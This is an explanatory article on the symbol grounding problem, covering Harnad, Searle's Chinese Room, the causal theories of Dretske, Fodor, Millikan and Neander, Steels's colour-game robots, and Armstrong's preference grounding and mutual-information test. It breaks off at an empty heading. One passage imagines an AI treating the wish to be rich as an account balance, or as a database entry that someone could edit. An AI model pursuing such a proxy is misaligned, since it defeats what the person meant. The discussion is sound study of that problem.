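# Symbol grounding in AI: how internal symbols connect to the world, and how human preferences connect to an AI's concepts

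## Two questions called symbol grounding

The symbol grounding problem, studied in philosophy and artificial intelligence, is the question of how symbols inside a computer or a mind come to be about things in the world. A symbol here is any internal state or token that a system manipulates and that someone can read as standing for something, such as a database entry or a pattern of activity in a neural network. Reference is the relation between a symbol and the thing it stands for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the question its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990).

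In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, used the same name for a rather different task, a step in a plan to teach AI systems what people want. A person frames a preference in a rough mental picture of the world, and the preference must then be translated into whatever concepts the AI uses. Here, causal grounding means tying a system's internal symbols to things in the world through causal relations, and preference grounding means restating the concepts in a human preference in terms of an AI's own concepts.

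### Symbols and shapes

Harnad had in mind the kind of machine that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, described in 1976. They proposed that a suitably organised system of physical symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) presents symbol grounding as the natural objection to this hypothesis.

Harnad's definition of a symbol system has eight parts. The system has physical tokens whose form is arbitrary, such as scratches on paper, holes in a tape, or events in a digital computer. Explicit rules, themselves made of tokens, govern what happens to the tokens. The rules combine and recombine tokens based only on their shapes, so the system contains both single tokens and composite strings. Finally, someone can systematically interpret the whole system, including its operations, for instance as describing objects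 and states of affairs.

Chess on paper fits the definition well. In 1948 Alan Turing wrote about a "paper machine", a chess program in plain language that a person carries out by hand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out, this person need not know how to play chess, or even that they are playing it. A string such as "N-QB7" can be meaningless to them. Replacing every "N" in the rules and the moves with a drawing of a teapot would not change how the program plays. An onlooker with a board reads the strings as knight moves, but the rules don't depend on that reading.

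Harnad contrasts symbol systems with a thermostat that turns the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above. The thermostat can be described as following that rule, but it contains no tokens that spell the rule out, so it is not a symbol system in his sense. However, the room's temperature physically changes the thermostat's state, whereas no knight physically affects the letter N that represents it in the chess program.

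### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle (1980) made the best-known argument against the idea that symbol manipulation could amount to a mind, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He discussed a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one, and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people answer no, although the story never states this. Schank's program could do the same because it had information about restaurants. Enthusiasts claimed that the program literally understood the story, which Searle disputed.

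Searle imagines doing the computer's job himself, alone in a locked room and knowing no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch to symbols in another by their shapes. The rules also tell him which shapes to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and a set of questions, and call what he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concludes that running the program cannot be what produces understanding.

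The systems reply, one of several early responses, is that the man understands nothing, but the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still know no Chinese.

The robot reply is closer to the subject of grounding. According to this reply, if the computer were put in a robot with a television camera and moving limbs, its symbols would be causally connected to actual hamburgers. Searle responds that the man in the room would just receive more Chinese symbols, some of them from a camera, without knowing which. He adds that anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that symbol manipulation alone is not enough, because they had to add causal relations to the outside world.

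Searle's answer to the robot reply looks weaker than his main argument, because it shows only that the man does not know what his symbols stand for. According to the causal theories of meaning surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state can represent hamburgers because it has the right causal connection to them, whether or not the system knows that its states mean anything. The philosopher David Chalmers raises a related objection in a parody of Searle's reasoning, which argues that because recipes are purely formal and form alone is not sufficient for crumbliness, nobody could make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. Unlike a list of rules on a shelf, a running computer is a physical machine with causes and effects. The Chinese Room is a good argument that rules about shapes do not settle what the shapes refer to, but a much weaker argument that no computer could have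 states that refer.

### The dictionary

Harnad uses Searle's room to illustrate his problem and adds an example of his own. Suppose you had to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. You look up a word and find a definition made of words you don't know, and looking those up only gives you more words. The dictionary is finite, so if every word in every definition has its own entry, you must eventually return to a word you have already looked up. Harnad compares this to a merry-go-round.

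Harnad considers this version difficult. Cryptologists do something very similar when they decipher an ancient language, but they can use their first language and a lifetime's experience of the world to guess what people are likely to have written about and look for a match. In his harder version, you have none of this help and must learn Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary alone. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and closer to the position of a purely symbolic model of the mind.

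A toy dictionary has two entries, which define "hot" as the opposite of "cold" and "cold" as the opposite of "hot". Both definitions are correct, but they would still be correct if the two words swapped meanings or meant "left" and "right", so they don't settle what either word means. Adding an entry that says ice is cold helps only a reader who already knows what "ice" means. Real dictionaries have far more structure and would rule out many more readings, but every added entry also brings in words whose meanings need to be settled.

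The two thought experiments raise different questions, though they are easy to confuse. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) conflates them when it puts Searle's man in the room with Harnad's dictionary. Searle asks whether using rules good enough to fool a native speaker amounts to understanding. Harnad asks how a learner who has only definitions could connect them to things at all. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points to two further differences. Searle's criticism covers neural networks as well as symbolic programs, whereas Harnad's covers only symbolic programs. Harnad is also hopeful, and proposes to start from symbols that name categories a system has learned to recognise through its senses.

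### Meaning without a reader

The dictionary learner is missing intrinsic meaning. Harnad contrasts this with meaning that is "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads. His example is the words in a book, which mean something only because readers understand them. Similarly, a spreadsheet column holds rent payments because the bookkeeper typed "rent" at the top, and the formulas would produce the same totals if the heading were "rainfall". Searle divides intentionality, the philosopher's word for being about something, in a similar way. Thoughts have original intentionality, while written sentences have derived intentionality. In his view, a computer's apparent intentionality is also derived and exists only in the heads of its programmers and users.

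"Intrinsic" here means only that no outside interpreter has to supply a symbol's meaning. That meaning may well still come from the symbol's connections with outside things.

Harnad reports that defenders of symbolic AI said meaning comes from connecting the system to the world "in the right way". He objects to the phrase because he thinks finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition. If every word in the dictionary's definitions were already connected to the world in this way, hardly anyone would need the definitions. His own standard requires a system to meet the eight formal criteria and to be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He admits that a system could meet this standard without having any subjective experience of meaning.

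Even people who work on causal grounding disagree somewhat about what needs solving. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) compares formulations by Luciano Floridi and Luc Steels and then offers another. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) separates a narrow sense, which covers reference to physical things, from a wide sense, which covers aboutness in general. All of these concern what a system's own symbols mean, not how to express one agent's concepts in terms of another's.

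### Ontologies, world models and utility functions

Preference grounding is about that, and explaining it requires three more ideas. An ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* gives the example of the word "tree", which means different things to a forester and a genealogist. The forester's ontology might include trunks, species and volumes of timber, and the genealogist's might include persons and lines of descent. Neither is mistaken, but the question "how many cubic metres of wood?" can't be answered in the genealogist's terms. An AI's native ontology is the one it uses for its own predictions and plans, whether or not people share it.

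A world model is a representation of how things behave, which a person or machine uses to predict what will happen. A commuter who knows that the 8:10 train fills up when it rains has a small world model. Its ontology contains trains, weather and seats, and she can use it to predict what will happen if she leaves five minutes later.

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. The commuter might give 10 to getting a seat, 6 to standing and 0 to missing the train. If she is certain to stand when she leaves early, that plan is worth 6. If leaving late gives her even odds of getting a seat or missing the train, that plan averages 5, so she should leave early.

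Her numbers attach to "seat", "standing" and "missed train", which are items in her ontology. Suppose she hands the decision to a planning program that models the station as a flow of bodies through doors. The program has no variable for seats, so it has nothing to attach the 10 to. In an interview for the podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong described how the same problem can arise over time within a single AI. He said one way to think about an AI becoming more capable is that its world model changes. If its goals keep their old definitions while the model changes, the result will go badly wrong.

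### "I wish I was rich"

Armstrong's 2019 plan was to combine a person's many preferences into a single utility function that an AI could act on. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he said that these preferences, which he calls partial preferences, exist within small mental models of part of the world. For example, someone who wants a friend's company at the cinema is thinking about little besides the film, themselves and the friend. A contextual model is the simplified mental model a person uses when stating or acting on a preference.

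One of his examples is "I wish I was rich". "I" could refer to the speaker today, the older person who would get to spend the money, or, in practice, a whole household. "Rich" could mean having a large bank balance, being able to buy things, having more than the neighbours, or never worrying about a bill. In ordinary life these mostly occur together, so the speaker has probably never had to choose among them.

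An AI that plans in terms of account records and flows of goods might have to choose one of those readings, because it may have a separate variable for each and none for "rich". Suppose it chooses the account balance. It would then count inflation that added three zeros to every account in the country as a success. This is a failure of preference grounding, and it can happen even if the AI's balance variable tracks real balances perfectly. Now suppose the AI correctly chooses purchasing power, but its variable for purchasing power actually tracks a figure in a government database. Someone could then satisfy the wish, as the AI represents it, by editing the database. This is a failure of causal grounding, and a better account of what the speaker meant would not fix it.

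Armstrong asked how anyone could find "I", "rich" and "I wish" among the neurons in a human brain. Tommer Argaman, a commenter on the plan, asked whether there was a second symbol grounding problem on the AI's side, because a preference can only affect the world through the AI's model of reality, its body and its actions. Argaman observed that an agent that learns to play a game solves this problem to some degree automatically, in a way that looks like a black box to people.

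Charlie Steiner's *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) states the difference most directly. In Steiner's reading, the agenda's "symbol grounding module" has to take partial preferences in their contextual models and "translate them into full preferences in the AI's native ontology". A full preference extends a partial preference to compare all possible worlds, but still only in the one respect that the partial preference was about. Steiner found this translation "a bit different than the symbol grounding I normally think about", which he described as "grounding of internal symbols by their causal relationship to reality".

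The remark is an aside near the end of a list of comments, and he hedged it. He thought the translation would require a really trustworthy grasp of the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Connecting a thermometer reading to a temperature doesn't require any grasp of the intentional stance.

| | Causal grounding | Preference grounding |
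|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A system's internal symbols and its causal contact with the world | A person's preference, the contextual model it belongs to, and the AI's native ontology |
| What comes out | Symbols that refer to things without an interpreter's help | The same preference, in terms the AI can plan with |
| What would count as an error | A symbol tracks the wrong thing: the variable for purchasing power follows a database entry | The restated preference favours outcomes the person did not mean: "rich" becomes a high account balance |

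## How causal contact with the world could fix what a symbol refers to

A thermostat's state depends on the temperature of the room whether or not anyone interprets it. Causal accounts of grounding try to explain reference by this kind of dependence. But any symbol has many causes and stands for only some of them. Philosophers and roboticists have proposed several ways to determine which ones.

### Horses, stripes and zebras

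Harnad's own proposal begins with two abilities, discrimination and identification. Discrimination is judging whether two inputs are the same and, if not, how different they are. Identification is giving one name to a class of inputs. A child who has never heard the word "horse" can discriminate a grey horse from a brown one, but can't identify either as a horse.

Harnad proposes that a system could tell things apart using iconic representations, which are internal analogue copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses. It could compare two horses by laying one icon over the other and registering the mismatch. Icons don't work for identifying objects, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another, as the icon of a horse gradually does into that of a mule. The system therefore also needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish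 horses from things it might confuse with them. Harnad thinks people learn most of these features from experience. He suggests that a neural network could learn them too, by receiving icons with feedback about their names and adjusting its weights until it names them correctly.

Harnad doesn't count the label "horse", produced whenever a horse is in view, as a symbol until the system can combine it with others by rule. For example, "zebra" can be defined as "horse" and "stripes". If the system can already identify horses and stripes, the new symbol inherits their grounding, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise the first one they meet. Harnad thinks the rest of a language could be grounded in the same way. Someone learning Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would find that each definition leads to more undefined words, but Harnad's learner avoids this problem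 because some words connect directly to things.

This account plausibly explains how a machine could learn to sort horses from mules, but it is less clear that it explains why "horse" refers to horses. Harnad describes the connection as purely causal, and he grants that an icon no more means a horse than a camera image does. He thinks the symbols get their meaning because the whole system meets his standard for picking out and describing things. But applying that standard requires knowing what the symbols refer to. If the detector also responds to one mule in fifty, its behaviour is consistent with being either a slightly faulty horse detector or a flawless detector of horses and certain mules.

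### Dretske's probability condition

The philosopher Dennis Stampe revived interest in causal theories in 1977 with the example of a photograph of one of two identical twins. The photograph looks equally like Judy and Trudy, but it is of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the theories that followed differ mainly in how they separate the causes that determine a symbol's meaning from those that don't.

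Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) used a relation taken from the mathematical theory of information. An event of type R indicates that C is the case if and only if, given certain background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1

In words, whenever R occurs, C is certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports Dretske's example of a doorbell. If the bell in some neighbourhood rings only when a person presses it, its ringing indicates that someone is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels begin ringing them, the ringing no longer indicates this. The condition runs only from R to C, so a bell that half of all visitors ignore still indicates a visitor when it rings.

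Now take a farmer with an internal symbol, "horse", that horses normally cause. On a dark night a cow causes it. The natural verdict is that the farmer has mistaken a cow for a horse. But suppose the symbol has occurred 1,000 times, 990 times because of a horse and 10 times because of a cow in the dark. Then:

P(horse | "horse") = 0.99

P(horse or cow in the dark | "horse") = 1

By Dretske's condition, the symbol indicates "horse or cow in the dark", not "horse". If the symbol means what it indicates, the farmer made no mistake, because the symbol also stands for cows in the dark. Lowering the required probability to 0.99 wouldn't help, since the longer description would still meet it.

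Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone who mistakes a fox for a dog. The problem threatens any causal theory, because a critic can always claim that the symbol also means whatever mistakenly caused it. Unlike smoke, which can't misrepresent fire, a thought can misrepresent a horse, and a theory of reference has to allow for that.

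Things other than horses can also cause the symbol "horse" without any mistake. Asking the farmer what used to pull hansom cabs may bring "horse" to mind, and a microelectrode in the right part of the brain might do the same. Every horse the farmer sees also causes the symbol by way of a pattern on the retina, so a causal theory has to explain why "horse" doesn't stand for that pattern.

Stampe's remedy was to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions. A stump with twelve rings shows that the tree was twelve years old, provided no year was too harsh for a ring to grow. Likewise, the farmer's symbol would stand for whatever causes it in good light and at a sensible distance. This excludes the cow but not the retinal pattern, which is also present in good light. Fodor also objected that even if the symbol means "horse" in daylight, something has to explain why it keeps that meaning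 at night, when the same method would give "horse or cow".

Dretske argued that learning fixes what a symbol refers to. A teacher shows a pupil horses in good light and stops when the symbol responds to horses and nothing else in the lessons. If anything else causes the symbol afterwards, that is an error. Fodor replied that learning has no clear end. This is a fair point about children, but the training of a neural network does end at a definite time. His more serious objection applies to networks too. If the pupil had seen a cow on a dark night just before the lessons ended, the cow would also have caused the symbol. So the pupil's training fits "horse or cow in the dark" just as well as "horse". The teacher would have corrected the pupil, but only because the teacher already meant horse.

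### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor offered his own way out. Cows in the dark cause "horse" only because horses do, whereas horses would cause it even if cows didn't. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a symbol "X" means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. anything else that causes "X"s does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round;
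3. this dependence holds at a single time, whatever the order in which the links arose.

If the farmer had a torch, cows would stop causing the symbol but horses would still cause it. If horses stopped causing the symbol, cows would too, because a cow causes it only when the farmer mistakes it for a horse. The symbol therefore means "horse", and applying it to a cow is a mistake. The same reasoning correctly answers the question about hansom cabs. The third condition deals with cases of conditioning, such as a dog that salivates at a bell only because it first salivated at food, even though salivation doesn't mean food.

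This answer is ingenious, but whether it works depends a lot on how one imagines cutting the link between horses and the symbol. Suppose horses came to look like giraffes overnight. Horses would no longer cause the farmer's symbol, but a cow in the dark still might, because it would still look the way horses used to. The encyclopedia gives a general version of this difficulty. If horses cause the symbol only through a single visual pattern, cutting the link from the pattern to the symbol cuts off horses too, while changing how horses look leaves the pattern's link intact. By Fodor's conditions, the symbol then means the pattern. Real recognition uses many patterns, sounds and smells, so there may be no single link on which all the others depend.

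Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that a microelectrode can cause almost any brain event, and that its power to do so does not depend on horses. If so, real symbols would rarely meet the second condition. The dependence of cows on horses also needs an explanation. The symbol is physically a pattern of neurons firing, and many things could set it off. The obvious reason why cows set it off only because horses do is that the symbol means "horse" and people confuse cows with horses. But that explanation assumes the symbol's meaning, which Fodor set out to explain.

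### Functions and the frog

The height of mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and air pressure, so the tube could serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. Whether it measures temperature or pressure depends on what it is for. Similarly, teleological theories say that what a symbol stands for depends on the function of the systems that produce or use it.

Most of these theorists define an item's function as whatever earlier items of the same type did that led to their selection. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is the function. A heart that can't pump still has this function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a symbol could have the function of marking horses even if a cow sometimes triggers it. Dretske adopted a view of this kind in the 1980s, in which a symbol represents what it has the function of indicating.

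He also found a problem with it. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment that is free of the oxygen they can't tolerate. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. In that case, the magnets misrepresent where the sediment is if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they are accurate if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. Their history fits both descriptions, because they led the bacteria to the sediment by aligning them with the field.

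Fodor made a similar objection using a frog that darts its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. If nearly all such things in the frog's habitat are flies, he argued, a fly detector and a detector of small dark moving things would have been equally useful, so natural selection can't have favoured one over the other. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. It favoured hearts for pumping and not for thumping, although the two always occurred together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this reply is right about hearts but doesn't settle the frog's case. The frog's ancestors got nutritious food by responding to small dark things, so both the response and the food helped them survive.

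In 1984, Ruth Millikan focused on the system that uses the frog's internal state to catch prey. Acting on that state helped frogs in the past only when there was food where they snapped. So the state means frog food, and a frog that snaps at a rolling lead pellet has made an error. Karen Neander focuses on the system that produces the state. The frog's visual system can't respond to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so, but selection could have favoured it for responding to small, dark, moving things. On her account, a frog that snaps at the pellet sees it correctly, while a brain-damaged frog that tries to catch the experimenter's hand misperceives the hand.

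Fodor's cutting test gives the same answer as Neander's account here. If flies turned large and pale, pellets would still cause the frog's state. But if the frog stopped responding to small dark moving things, neither flies nor pellets would cause it.

Millikan's theory handles the farmer's case more easily. Someone who acts on the symbol "horse" may fetch a saddle and try to ride. This works if the animal is a horse and fails if it is a cow, so the symbol stands for horses. Neander's theory covers only perception, so it would apply to the farmer's visual impression of a horse's shape. That impression is wrong because a cow doesn't have that shape.

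| Account | What the frog's state stands for | Is snapping at a pellet an error? | Is the cow in the dark an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske's probability condition | Whatever is certain to be there when the state occurs | No | No |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | A small, dark, moving thing | No | Yes, if cows depend on horses in the way he describes |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes | Yes |
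| Neander | A small, dark, moving thing | No | Yes, about its shape |

Millikan's method can give strange results. A fly carrying a disease would not have helped the frog, nor would a healthy fly with a hungry crow beside it, so critics ask why the frog's state doesn't mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Paul Pietroski made a related objection in 1992 with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some kimu see red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's new state means something like "fewer snorf this way", yet the kimu would run eagerly towards a red flag planted among the snorf. Millikan accepts the result and answers that an animal can represent properties that never cause its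 symbols. For example, a tortoise can think that there is food ahead, although it can't see nutrition.

David Papineau, who published his theory in the same year as Millikan, starts with desires. On his theory, a desire's content is the effect that led past selection to favour it, and a belief's content is whatever must be true for acting on it to satisfy the desire. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge, the belief behind the trip is that there is food in the fridge. One objection is that people often want something other than the effect selection favoured. Somebody may want sex and not babies, even if selection favoured the desire because it led to babies.

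Dretske's 1986 response to the bacteria seems more promising than any of these for separating a thing from its appearance. He required that a creature be able to keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing. The bacteria have only their magnets. A farmer who doubts what is in the field can walk closer, listen, light a lamp or ask a neighbour, and can learn further checks later. No fixed list of appearances covers all these checks, so it is hard to say that the farmer's symbol stands for an appearance. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, which makes the list finite. That is a gap in Dretske's argument, but having many independent ways of detecting horses is still good evidence that a symbol tracks horses.

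### Names and chains of use

The accounts so far apply best to things a creature can detect. But the farmer can also think about Bucephalus, Alexander the Great's horse, which nobody has seen for over two thousand years. Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) and Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) explain this kind of reference by the history of a word. Someone first gives a thing a name, perhaps while pointing at it. Other people pick up the name, intending to use it for the same thing, and pass it on. A speaker at the end of this chain refers to the thing first named, even if most of what they believe about it is false.

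Putnam admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he used it as part of a community in which some people could tell them apart. He also imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, which he called "XYZ". A person there could be in the same internal state as someone on Earth and use the same word, "water", yet refer to XYZ.

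This account easily handles the case of the farmer who mistakes a cow for a horse in the dark. The farmer learned "horse" from people who used it for horses, and one error doesn't change what the word refers to. The account doesn't apply to the frog, which learned no words from anyone. It is also relevant to language models, which learn their words from people.

However, intending to use a word as others do is already a thought about something, so the chain explains what words refer to by relying on thoughts that already refer. The initial naming raises a problem too. Someone who points at a horse also points at a mammal, a brown thing and a left flank, so pointing alone doesn't settle that the new word applies to horses in general. This is much the same difficulty as the disjunction problem. A word's reference can also shift along the chain, when a mistake is repeated often enough to become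 the correct use. Gareth Evans noted in 1973 that "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, and came to name the island after Marco Polo misunderstood it.

### A ban on built-in meaning

A word's history passes on meaning from people who already have it. The philosophers Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), ruled this out as a solution for machines. Under their "zero semantical commitment condition", an artificial agent must not start with any meanings or receive them from someone who already has them. It may have its own non-semantic resources for computing and perceiving. They tested eight proposals, including Harnad's, and concluded that none met the condition.

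Taddeo and Floridi argue against Harnad by imagining PERC, a robot that has a video camera and follows his plan. PERC is supposed to form categories such as "quadruped animal". If its neural network learns from labelled examples, people chose the examples and supplied the feedback. If it looks for patterns without labels, its designers still built biases into it, and someone has to check whether the patterns make sense. Taddeo and Floridi conclude that in both cases the meaning comes from outside the robot.

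They also consider a defence that resembles George Berkeley's criticism of John Locke. Locke thought people form the general idea of a horse by collecting what horses have in common. Berkeley thought people have ideas only of particular horses, and let one stand for the rest. PERC could likewise use one horse to represent the others, without identifying their common features. But something would still have to group the horses together, pick one as the model, and determine that it represents the others by its four legs and not by its white coat.

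The condition looks too strict. Human infants have inherited biases in perception, and adults correct their words, so people might not meet it either. Taddeo and Floridi include "educational" capacities among the resources an agent may have but object to training examples and feedback, so it is unclear what kinds of teaching they would allow. They also confuse how a symbol got its meaning with whether it still needs an interpreter. A parent may teach a child the word "horse", but the child can keep using it without the parent there to interpret it. Harnad's original complaint was about symbols that mean something only to a reader.

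In 2007 Taddeo and Floridi proposed their own solution, which derives an agent's first meanings from its actions. Critics have replied that it also fails Taddeo and Floridi's condition.

### Steels's robots

The roboticist Luc Steels agreed that meanings supplied by people don't ground a robot's symbols, and claimed that his robots had grounded theirs without them. *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (Steels, 2008) begins with Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s. Shakey could follow a command to go to the next room and approach a big pyramid, but programmers had worked out in advance how it should apply "big" and "pyramid". Later robots learned such methods from examples. Steels thinks the meaning still came from people, who chose the examples and supplied words from an existing language.

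His own experiments used cameras on movable mounts, then dog-like robots, and then humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall. In the colour guessing game, two robots walk up to a table of coloured samples. One, picked at random, is the speaker. It chooses a sample, finds a colour category that fits this sample and none of the others, and says its word for that category. The hearer looks up the word in its own vocabulary, applies the matching category, and points at a sample. The game succeeds if the speaker confirms that this is the sample it chose.

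The robots start with no colour categories and no words. Each category is a region around a typical colour. When a speaker can't separate its chosen sample from the rest, it creates a new category and adjusts the boundaries over later games. When it has no word for a category, it makes one from random syllables, such as "wabado" or "bolima". After a failed game, the hearer uses the feedback to guess what an unknown word meant. When a link between a word and a category leads to success, both robots raise its score and lower the scores of competing links. After a failure, they lower the score of the link they used.

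Steels reports results for a population of 20 agents, which shared robot bodies by loading and saving their internal states between games. The agents settled on a common vocabulary and succeeded in almost every game. Their colour categories also grew more alike, though never identical. Talking to one another helped align these categories, since agents that only practised telling colours apart succeeded at that task but ended up with categories that differed much more from one agent to another.

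This is good evidence that machines can invent categories and agree on words for them without human labels. Whether it meets Taddeo and Floridi's condition depends on what counts as built in. Steels's team wrote the rules of the game and defined success as pointing at the chosen sample. In the discussion printed with his chapter, the robotics researcher Deb Roy asked Steels what he regarded as innate. Steels named basic mechanisms such as associative memory and the ability to handle sequences. That seems reasonable, and it gives the robots about as much as infants are born with.

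It is a weaker answer to the question about reference. For Steels, a symbol is grounded if the agent has an effective method, such as a classifier, for deciding which objects it applies to. The farmer also has such a method, and it picks out cows on dark nights. Unlike Dretske's original condition, the robots' game does have a standard for error, because a hearer that points at the wrong sample fails. But suppose "wabado" is the robots' word for yellow, and someone replaces the white lamp above the table with a yellow one. A white sample now looks yellow to both cameras. The speaker calls it "wabado", the hearer points at it, and the game succeeds. So we can't tell from success in the game whether the word refers to yellow surfaces or to whatever looks yellow through the cameras.

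Steels later stated his claim more cautiously. In the abstract of a talk, *Tackling the symbol grounding problem* (Steels, 2012), he said that some aspects of the problem had been solved and others had not. *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a review of the field, concludes that research is most needed on how to get from symbols that point to things to symbols that relate to one another. In the colour game, each word names one category, and the robots never have to combine "horse" and "stripes" to make "zebra".

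## Testing whether an internal variable stands for something in the world

Changing the lamp and watching what the robots do is a way to test whether their word "wabado" refers to yellow surfaces or to whatever looks yellow through their cameras. Armstrong built an approach to grounding on checks of this kind. In a 2018 essay, *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, he proposed asking whether one particular symbol is well grounded for one particular concept. He argued that much of the work on grounding had focused on the wrong question, how symbols might in theory be grounded.

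### Prediction as the test

Armstrong's criterion involves an internal variable X, a quantity x in the world, and a set of environments E:

X is a symbol for x in E if and only if knowing X allows one to predict x well within E.

For example, X could be the reading inside a thermostat, x the temperature of the room, and E all rooms where the thermometer hangs in the shade. One way to measure how well X predicts x is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

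I(X; x) = H(x) − H(x | X)

Here H(x) is the uncertainty about x, in bits, before anyone looks at X. The conditional entropy H(x | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose a room is hot or cold with even odds, so that H(x) is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. A sensor reports "hot" or "cold" and errs with probability e in either case. The remaining uncertainty is then

H(x | X) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

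If the sensor is wrong a tenth of the time, this comes to about 0.47 bits, so the sensor carries about 0.53 bits. Nearly half a bit is lost, even though most readings are right, because nobody can tell from a reading whether it is wrong.

| How often the sensor errs | Uncertainty left | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A tenth of the time | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 0 bits |
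| Always | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The sensor in the last row is always wrong, yet it is as informative as a perfect one, because anyone who knows about the fault can reverse the readings. However, a furnace wired to it would heat hot rooms and leave cold ones cold. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation", describes a similar case. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip their view will at first reach left for an object on their right. Their visual system still carries as much information about the object as before, so a measure of information alone gives no reason to say that it misrepresents the object's location.

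Armstrong also suggests low conditional entropy as a measure, but it can conflict with mutual information. If the room is hot only one day in a hundred, H(x) is 0.08 bits. A broken sensor stuck on "cold" leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so it looks excellent by conditional entropy even though it carries no information. A perfect sensor carries only 0.08 bits of information, so it looks terrible by mutual information. Dividing the mutual information by H(x) fixes both problems, giving 0 for the broken sensor and 1 for the perfect one.

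### From the laboratory to an adversary

Armstrong includes the set of environments because arguments about understanding often leave it out. One person says X is a symbol for x and gives an example where it works. A critic then gives an environment where X does not correspond to x, and concludes that the agent never really understood x. If both specify which environments they mean, they may not disagree.

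His main example has four internal variables that might stand for the average temperature around an agent. The first is the reading in a thermostat, which depends on the current in a wire from a thermometer. The second is a person's feeling that it is hot here. The third is an estimate made by a person who is highly motivated to get the temperature right and can use thermometers. The fourth is an estimate made by an idealised, superintelligent robot with the same motivation.

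The feeling of heat predicts temperature poorly almost everywhere, because fever, anger or having just come in from the cold can change how hot someone feels. Armstrong includes it because the concept of temperature came from this feeling.

In a laboratory, the other three variables all track the temperature. In ordinary conditions, someone might leave the thermometer in the sun. The person or the robot would move it into the shade, but the thermostat would register too high a temperature. If this made the thermostat wrong a tenth of the time in the hot-or-cold example, the mutual information between its variable and the temperature would drop from 1 bit to 0.53. An unsophisticated adversary who tries to fool all three would fool only the thermostat, because the person and the robot can protect their measurements. A cleverer adversary would fool the person too, but not the robot. Armstrong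 expects even the robot to fail in some possible environments, because no computable agent can do well in every one.

Armstrong hesitates to say that the person in the fourth situation doesn't understand temperature. Someone who learned about the trick might be able to correct for it, but no information would make the thermostat behave correctly. This resembles Dretske's requirement that a creature be able to keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. Armstrong adds that a failure counts against the agent only if x is well defined in that environment, which is true of temperature more often than of "natural" or "good".

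In the laboratory, the thermostat's reading tracks both the temperature and the current in the wire. In ordinary conditions it tracks the current much better, so Armstrong concludes that the thermostat is really measuring current.

Armstrong thinks this also explains Searle's view that thermostats have no beliefs about temperature, since a thermostat's variables correlate poorly with temperature in general. This seems to misread Searle. The man in the Chinese Room makes no mistakes, so Searle's objection doesn't depend on them, and Armstrong has replaced Searle's question with a different one that an experiment can answer.

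### Black cats and white dogs

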